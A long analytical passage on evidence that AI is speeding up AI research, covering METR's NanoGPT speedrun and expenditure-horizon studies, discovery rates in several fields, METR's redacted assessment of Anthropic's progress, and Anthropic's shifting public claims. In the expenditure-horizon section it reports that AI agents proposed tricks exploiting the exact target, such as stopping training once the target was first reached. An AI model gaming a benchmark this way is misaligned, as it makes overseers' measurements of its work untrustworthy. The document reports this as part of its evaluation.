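All three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Labs can easily use these fields for reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. However, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which converts the scores into human working time, also found that one curve fitted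 well from June 2023 to February 2026, with that time doubling about every five months.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Whether progress is accelerating then depends on the scale. Time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years would be steady progress on a logarithmic scale but rapid acceleration on a linear one. Counting doublings of effective compute would partly avoid this problem, but outsiders can't measure effective compute directly.

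### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that measures progress in algorithms more directly, because the task and hardware stay the same. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and try to reach a fixed accuracy at predicting web text as quickly as possible. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (April 2026), METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

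Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas that contestants adapted from existing work sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented by a factor of 1.6. (These multiply to 32 because of rounding.) Most of the first 20 records, up to January 2025, came from imported or adapted ideas. The only invention among those 20 was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted. A third of the later records came from new inventions.

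The contest's early pace is a poor baseline for research speed because contestants were largely catching up with what the field already knew. A comparison of 2024 with 2026 would show a slowdown even if research had become faster.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Specialist teams built these agents specifically for machine-learning research. Most of the agents' changes were technical improvements, such as better use of memory. One agent, Station, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but noted that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. The teams didn't disclose how much compute they used, and the public record doesn't show how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents.

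The contest also runs at a much smaller scale than frontier research. METR cites an estimate that training a model of GPT-2's ability on fixed hardware became about 700 times as fast between 2019 and 2026. That is a speedup of about 2.5 times a year, whereas Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year. Because its models are small, the contest misses techniques that help only at large scale. It also leaves out everything that happens after initial training.

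### The expenditure horizon

A count of records doesn't show whether the agents were worth their cost. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent is the better choice only for budgets below that.

METR first estimated how much a 1% speedup costs when people do the work. Two leading contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours for each 1%. An AI judge that read the code for recent records estimated 10 hours for each 1%. But the judge had underestimated the hours spent on the six records, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs $2,400, and METR used $2,500.

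METR then had six AI models try to improve on the contest's 78th record, from March 2026. Each had 32 H100 chips, and a five-day run cost on the order of $10,000, including model usage and the chips for experiments. Because training times vary by chance, METR repeated every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the repeat runs, so their horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

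Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at $3,300. After spending that much, it had made training about 1.3% faster, which is what people would have achieved for the same money. It ended at only about 1.5%, while people with $10,000 would have reached 4%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and ended at about 1%. The horizons are well below the total amounts the agents spent because they found most of their improvements early.

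METR compares the agents' progress to picking apples. An agent quickly takes the apples within reach and then picks few more, and a second agent of the same kind would find few left. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to settings. Both leading models also proposed tricks that exploited the exact target, such as stopping as soon as the model being trained first reached it. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. They praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

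The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle row is probably unfair to the agents. METR left out about 500 hours that one contestant spent thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The starting code also contained some improvements by other AI agents, which left fewer easy gains. And METR tested only agents working alone, although a researcher directing an agent might do better than either would alone.

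The speedup was still 1.5% at best, whereas contestants had cut training time by 57% since January 2025. METR therefore concluded that autonomous agents had made a minimal difference to progress in NanoGPT so far.

### Vulnerabilities, mathematics and optimisation

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined the overall rate of discovery in three fields, including discoveries not credited to AI. They chose January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might become visible. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

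Reports of software security vulnerabilities rose sharply. The rates below assume that reports continue for the rest of 2026 at the pace of the year so far.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Annual rate relative to 2025 | Reports marked as AI discoveries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8.3 | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 10.9 | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 | 11% |
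| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 | 1.3% |

These ratios count minor and dangerous flaws equally. Severe vulnerabilities generally increased less. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. However, attacks can come months or years after a report.

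Mathematics probably sped up too. Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. So Cunningham and Rush also checked older lists of open problems and found three that people had solved with AI's help in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. They considered this only weak evidence of acceleration.

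Algorithmic optimisation, the field closest to AI research, showed no clear acceleration. Cunningham and Rush examined seven long-running series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest for image recognition, the chess program Stockfish and commercial software for planning problems. Stockfish has gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and only one of its updates, a 0.6% increase in speed, is credited to a language model. An AI system cut the image-recognition record by about 23%, but some earlier improvements were as large.

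Some of these series could hardly have shown an acceleration by August. The planning software has one major release a year, and the 2026 release was not yet out. Nobody had improved the text-compression record since October 2023. NanoGPT is more informative, but it improved little from January to August 2025 and has improved regularly since. Unreported use of AI might explain part of that change.

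Cunningham and Rush offer four explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. AI may be better suited to some problems than to others. Companies may keep their algorithmic discoveries secret. Finally, the data may be better for vulnerabilities.

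Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, since a computer can time a training run at least as easily as it can confirm a security flaw. A more plausible explanation, which would fit the apple-picking account, is that people had already searched NanoGPT more thoroughly. Its contestants had spent two years improving one short program, while most of the world's software has had little expert security review. Frontier labs might be in between, because their systems are much larger than NanoGPT but many skilled people already work on them.

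### METR's November 2026 update

METR's latest public results suggest that AI is still improving quickly at long, well-specified tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon suite (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

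That is fast, but no faster than the tenfold annual growth in the earlier essay, which also means a doubling every 3.6 months. The long-run figures imply the same rate. In METR's original paper on the measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al. (2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, and the two publications are 20 months apart, so the time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months.

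The public time horizon shows no further acceleration in 2026, although METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had begun to advance about twice as fast. Both findings could be right. The time horizon covers all developers and is harder to measure for long tasks, since METR has to estimate how long people would need for many of them. AI assistance might also have prevented the slowdown that the earlier essay predicted, in which case the trend would look steady despite AI's contribution.

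Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design could meet the bar without being useful to METR's own researchers. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgment matters for AI research because people at OpenAI and Anthropic still make most of the decisions about what to study and which results to believe.

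OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data like this with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap of that size would not affect the pace of progress, because both horizons would still double at the same rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend. Four months is a short period, and employees may give harder tasks to better models. If the difference in growth rates lasts, though, benchmark trends overstate how quickly AI is becoming useful to researchers.

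### Inflated claims or a lagging record

Agents with plenty of chips found improvements worth only 1% to 1.5% in NanoGPT, and the public series on optimisation hardly moved while Anthropic's staff reported being several times as productive. One interpretation is that the labs exaggerate. The results on judgment help explain how the public gains could be small even if the staff reports are accurate, since an agent can write experiments quickly without having many good ideas for them.

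The other interpretation is that outside tests lag behind what labs can do with AI and understate it. METR's best NanoGPT results came from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and labs have more capable models. METR's budget was also small compared with a lab's. Experiments took up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which leaves $1,000 to $3,000 of a $10,000 run for the model itself. By August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using that much AI in two to five working days.

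Labs also have good reasons to keep algorithmic advances secret. Anthropic had METR remove material from its assessment that could help other developers, and it has restricted how much Claude Fable 5 helps outsiders build frontier models. The examples that companies publish are fairly modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped increase the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

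The public record is much better evidence against large claims than against moderate ones. If AI had made algorithmic research five times as fast for everyone by mid-2026, the speedup should have been visible in the open contests. A moderate speedup would be easy to miss. Rush's estimate of 1.6 for researcher uplift at Anthropic implies a software progress multiplier of about 1.3 under Greenblatt's central conversion. The NanoGPT contest has averaged about four records a month since January 2025, or 28 in seven months. A multiplier of 1.3 would add eight records to those 28. Chance could easily add or remove five, and the contest's slow and busy periods have differed by more than that.

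Secrecy better explains a lack of new published algorithms than a lack of new capabilities in released models. A lab can keep a training method secret, but once it releases a model, outsiders can measure what the model can do. If unpublished research has become much faster, the benchmark scores of released models should eventually rise faster too, unless compute grows more slowly or new ideas become harder to find.

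## METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records, including scores for models the company had not released. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR could publish some of the scores behind the first conclusion, but the second relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic didn't allow it to publish.

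### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff assessed Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

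Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's test results for them.

Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered for a conclusion, but not what Anthropic had removed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but outsiders would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to calculate a software progress multiplier.

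METR was not paid for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Reading a rate of progress from AECI

METR's main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on the same scale, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

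1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with a capability equal to the difficulty is expected to score 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models connect their tests.

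Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, the public and internal data overlap so little that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

METR fitted one slope to Anthropic's scores before October 2025 and another to those after it. It dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in one year Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at its earlier pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who replotted METR's graph puts the later trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before.

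The comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, a longer period than the single preceding year in Cotra's summary. A ratio of AECI slopes is also only a rough guide to the pace of effective compute. The two match if each additional AECI point requires the same proportional increase in effective compute at every level of the scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

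The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among tasks, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

These assumptions matter because they can stretch one part of the scale more than another. Suppose models gained 15 points in the year before the break and 28.5 in the year after it, a ratio of 1.9. If a different assumption shrank the upper part of the scale by a third, the same test results would give a later gain of 19 points and a ratio of 1.27.

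High scores make the scale even harder to determine. If *a* is 0.1, a model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2%, and one 50 points above it should score 99.3%. That ten-point difference in capability changes the result on only about one question in a hundred. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to this range.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. Mythos Preview was much better than the models before it, perhaps because of a single jump. If capabilities rose by 15 points a year and also jumped by 10 points halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by 30 points a year, double the actual rate before and after the jump.

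With only the public models, one can argue that this happened. But the newer unreleased models continued the steeper trend, which made a lasting change look more likely. The same commenter, dprkay, considers a combination plausible, with a jump at Mythos and then a slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. On that account, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

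When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are less reliable and the higher figure for Anthropic could be closer to the truth. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR also says its estimate could be too high because of benchmark overfitting and an unusually slow historical pace, among other reasons.

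METR based its overall judgment on the redacted evidence as well as AECI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attached no probability to this range, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. Even if correct, the estimate may not apply to open-ended work, where models did worse in METR's other tests.

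### Ruling out training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute grows in most years, so the old trend already reflects ordinary growth. Compute would have to grow faster than before to steepen the trend.

In the hypothetical lab described at the start, algorithms supply two doublings of effective compute a year and training compute supplies one. If algorithmic progress stayed the same, doubling the overall pace would require four doublings a year from training compute, which means growing it sixteenfold each year instead of twofold. That increase would be obvious in a company's records, which may be why METR is much more confident about training compute than about AI's contribution.

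This does not rule out a large contribution from experiment compute, which would show up as faster algorithmic progress.

### Crediting AI with about 80%

METR judges that factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress first accelerated in late 2025. The public evidence about AI tools at that time supports this, because it implies a speedup too small to have caused most of a doubling. Under Greenblatt's central conversion, his estimate of 1.3 for the uplift from Opus 4.5 would make overall progress only 1.1 times as fast, and the staff's own average answer of 1.5 from August 2025 would make it less than 1.2 times as fast.

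By October 2026, METR thought AI likely accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though this was a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. METR said it had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

The published interviews give some idea of how AI might have become the main cause. One researcher said that staff now test far more ideas with AI's help, and described experiments that nobody had bothered to run before because the code took a day or two to write. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring. A third, researcher L, favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. These quotations show that some people with inside knowledge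 doubted that AI was the main cause, but they are too few to show how opinion was divided across the company.

METR gave little weight to the staff's estimate that AI made them about 12 times faster, which came from informal Slack polls conducted with emoji reactions. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. The 80% is therefore mainly a judgment about how much AI helped people.

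Outsiders can use the published AECI scores to dispute the slope, but the 80% is much harder to dispute because checking it would require the measures of algorithmic progress, a record of experiment compute and the identity of the redacted non-AI factor. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI were also redacted.

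### What 80% of a doubling means as a multiplier

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. The overall progress multiplier would then be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67. It is less than 2 because some of the speedup would have happened without AI.

Another way to divide the credit is by proportional growth, which gives AI a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 is between the two methods' results for AI. As the first method shows, the choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty in the two inputs.

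| Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 | Multiplier if AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3 |

All of these figures assume that Anthropic would at least have kept up its old pace without AI. That might be wrong, because ideas get harder to find. If hiring, extra chips and new methods would have been only just enough to hold the pace at 1 without AI, the multiplier would be 2 even though they had also helped.

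### Kaplan's figures on loss and training compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released his company's record of pretraining loss and suggested that labs use this measure to set limits on development. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presents Anthropic's own record and describes the measure's weaknesses. Anthropic's data help separate the effects of algorithms from those of compute.

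Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. AECI covers the finished model, so the two can give different results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
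| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared between Anthropic and OpenAI. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3, which got much more of its ability from reinforcement learning. A company can also shift its loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test.

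The three Claude models are especially useful for judging METR's baseline. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 3.7 Sonnet eight months later. The ten-point gain equals 15 points a year, about the pace implied for the whole baseline. So for those eight months, Anthropic's models improved at the usual rate with almost no change in pretraining loss. A measure of algorithmic progress based on loss alone would have shown almost no progress.

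Some of that improvement may still have come from compute, because reinforcement learning uses chips too. But Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

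Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This fits METR's view that training compute did not cause the acceleration, though a ceiling on most models' training compute does not show how that compute grew from year to year. If algorithms supply nine tenths of progress instead of Greenblatt's two thirds, doubling overall progress requires a software progress multiplier of 2.1 instead of 2.5. With Greenblatt's central labour exponent, the uplift needed falls from 5.3 to 3.9.

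None of these data show whether people or AI found the better algorithms, because loss and AECI would be the same either way.

### The argument that research compute did much of the work

The most direct challenge to the 80% figure is *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). It argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments, because otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test. After accounting for the extra compute, the paper attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI.

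This can happen under Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the proportional increase and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% gives 44%. If overall progress doubles, an AI share of 44% implies an overall multiplier of about 1.3, compared with 1.67 for a share of 80%.

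Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from a record of what it did. Chips are hard to get quickly, and Anthropic also needs them to serve customers. Experiment compute was already growing during the baseline period, so only growth beyond that trend would count. But Kaplan's figures make a large increase more plausible. If most final training runs stayed below 10^26 operations, Anthropic could have put much of its growing compute supply into experiments. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

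Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. Suppose Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test. One could credit AI with the effect of those chips, since the company might not have bought them otherwise. But a progress multiplier holds the lab's chips fixed, so the effect of the extra ones should be credited to compute.

METR could have settled much of this with published figures for Anthropic's experiment compute over time. It had planned a narrower check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

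### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Another objection is that Anthropic's later speedup may have had the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score across all developers began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, attributes this speedup mainly to OpenAI, the first company to release reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup that year, but their trend steepened by a similar factor in late 2025, a change visible even in public ECI scores.

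Each company seems to have roughly doubled its pace once. If AI agents had caused a second, separate acceleration, one might expect the industry's frontier to be moving at about four times its original pace. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speedup shouldn't simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving about a year late.

This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, almost exactly when the industry sped up, so the baseline for all developers together already includes the faster pace, while the one for Anthropic alone mostly covers a slower period.

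Kaplan's figures offer some support. From GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI gained 15.5 AECI points with no improvement in loss, while Anthropic gained ten from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI may therefore have benefited more from reinforcement learning at first, leaving Anthropic more to gain later. But the Claude figures show that Anthropic was getting large gains from the later stages of training well before October 2025, so just discovering that such training works can't explain its acceleration.

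METR partly agrees with this account, since it credits much of the acceleration in late 2025 to factors other than AI. The disagreement is over why the faster pace continued. A one-time gain should fade once a lab has exploited it, and AI assistance could have kept the pace up as the gain faded. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted for more than a year after 2024, even though its agents were much weaker then. The persistence of Anthropic's trend is therefore not enough to show that AI sustained it, and METR's case depends on the interviews and redacted measures.

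### Forecasters who expected less

The result surprised some people who had followed the question closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, its multiplier would be 1.67, well above that range. But METR also said it would not be surprised by a lower pace of 1.3. With the same 80% share, AI's multiplier would then be 1.23, which is within the range. METR's report is a good reason to raise Greenblatt's estimate, but it doesn't rule out the original one.

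Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. He had already thought progress was accelerating this much, and Anthropic's system cards had recently given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. He thinks METR published only the part of its argument that it was allowed to, and that the full case is probably stronger. That may be true, but METR also says the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways, so readers can't assume that all of it supports the same conclusion.

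Cotra found the report more striking than Mowshowitz did, calling it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had done so. She also extrapolates the trend to superintelligence within a year.

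Cotra supports the result with a calculation of researcher uplift. If AI has doubled overall progress, she estimates that algorithmic progress must be about 2 to 3 times as fast. She treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so the uplift must be roughly the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10 because the remaining ideas are harder to find after months of faster progress. This estimate is close to the 12 that staff reported.

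The agreement is weaker support than it looks. Cotra describes her estimate as very uncertain, and the staff figure comes from emoji polls that METR treated as very loose evidence. Her calculation also attributes the whole doubling to AI. Using METR's 80% share instead lowers the overall multiplier to 1.67. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, the software progress multiplier is 2 and the uplift is 4, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. That adjustment would have to triple the uplift to match the staff's answer.

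## How far developers' own claims can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence about how AI affects research at leading labs comes from the labs themselves. Even METR's assessment relied on Anthropic's records. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Anthropic's 2026 statements are a useful test of how far to trust such evidence, because METR saw some of the non-public material behind them.

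### Anthropic's statements from February to November

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| February, risk report | Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research | Mainly the survey of 16 staff |
| April, Mythos Preview system card | Doubling progress through productivity would take about ten times the uplift it observed | A staff poll, its benchmark index and interviews whose details it withheld |
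| August, risk report | AI made research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2 | Leading indicators, with more detail in a private version |
| Autumn, system cards for Opus 5.5 and a Haiku model | Speedups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 | For the second figure, apparently the benchmark trend without the newest internal models |
| November 2, share-offering documents | It "may imminently meet" its threshold | Unpublished internal estimates and expectations |
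| November 9, Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain | The model did not seem close to replacing research staff |
| November 10, share-offering documents | It had met the threshold | Its overall rate of progress and unpublished expectations for future models |

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies need to sell shares to the public, on October 26 and amended it twice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the first amendment, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares all three versions. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that it had already missed one in this way. On November 10, it removed a sentence saying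 that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, and declared that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. This is compatible with the previous day's system card, which concerns a single model.

Anthropic's measured speedup hardly rose, although the table might seem to show its research getting faster. By April, its benchmark index was already improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, and its later figures were near the bottom of that range or below it. The larger change was in how much of the speedup Anthropic credited to AI. In April it mainly credited human researchers. In August, Zinner reports, it was still fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. In November it also began to rely on forecasts. Outsiders can check some of the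 benchmark scores but have little evidence for checking the attribution or the forecasts.

### The February report and its survey

METR examined the February statement in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

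Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff. On the key question, whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 would have given that answer if they had thought the chance was 40%, so even a unanimous result would have been consistent with a large risk, and a bigger sample would not have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

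METR considered the sample size and Anthropic's framing of the survey minor problems. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the stricter safety level that a more capable model would require, and Anthropic told staff in the first sentence that their answers were a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees could easily have inferred which answer the company expected.

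Anthropic followed up only with the five survey participants whose answers implied a higher risk. Staff may find it harder to defend a worrying answer in a direct message than to give it in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic reported that none of the participants ended up believing the model met the standard, but one of the five never answered the question directly. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct this, so METR wrote a second version of its review that took the correction into account.

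METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had looked only for full automation. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research. Even a perfect version of the survey question would not have detected this speedup, because it could happen without any employee being replaceable.

METR thought the survey's wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do, whereas its own trials had shown that developers overstate how much AI speeds them up. Both biases could have affected the same 16 people, who might have exaggerated how much faster Opus 4.6 made them and also underestimated how soon it could replace a colleague. It would therefore be wrong to apply a single discount to everything a company's staff report.

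METR could still agree that the risk was low because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Outsiders can't check claims about unreleased models or the pace of a company's research in the same way. The review also came late, since by May Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, which neither its February report nor METR's review covered.

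### A private estimate just below 2

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI but did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a statement it left out of the public version.

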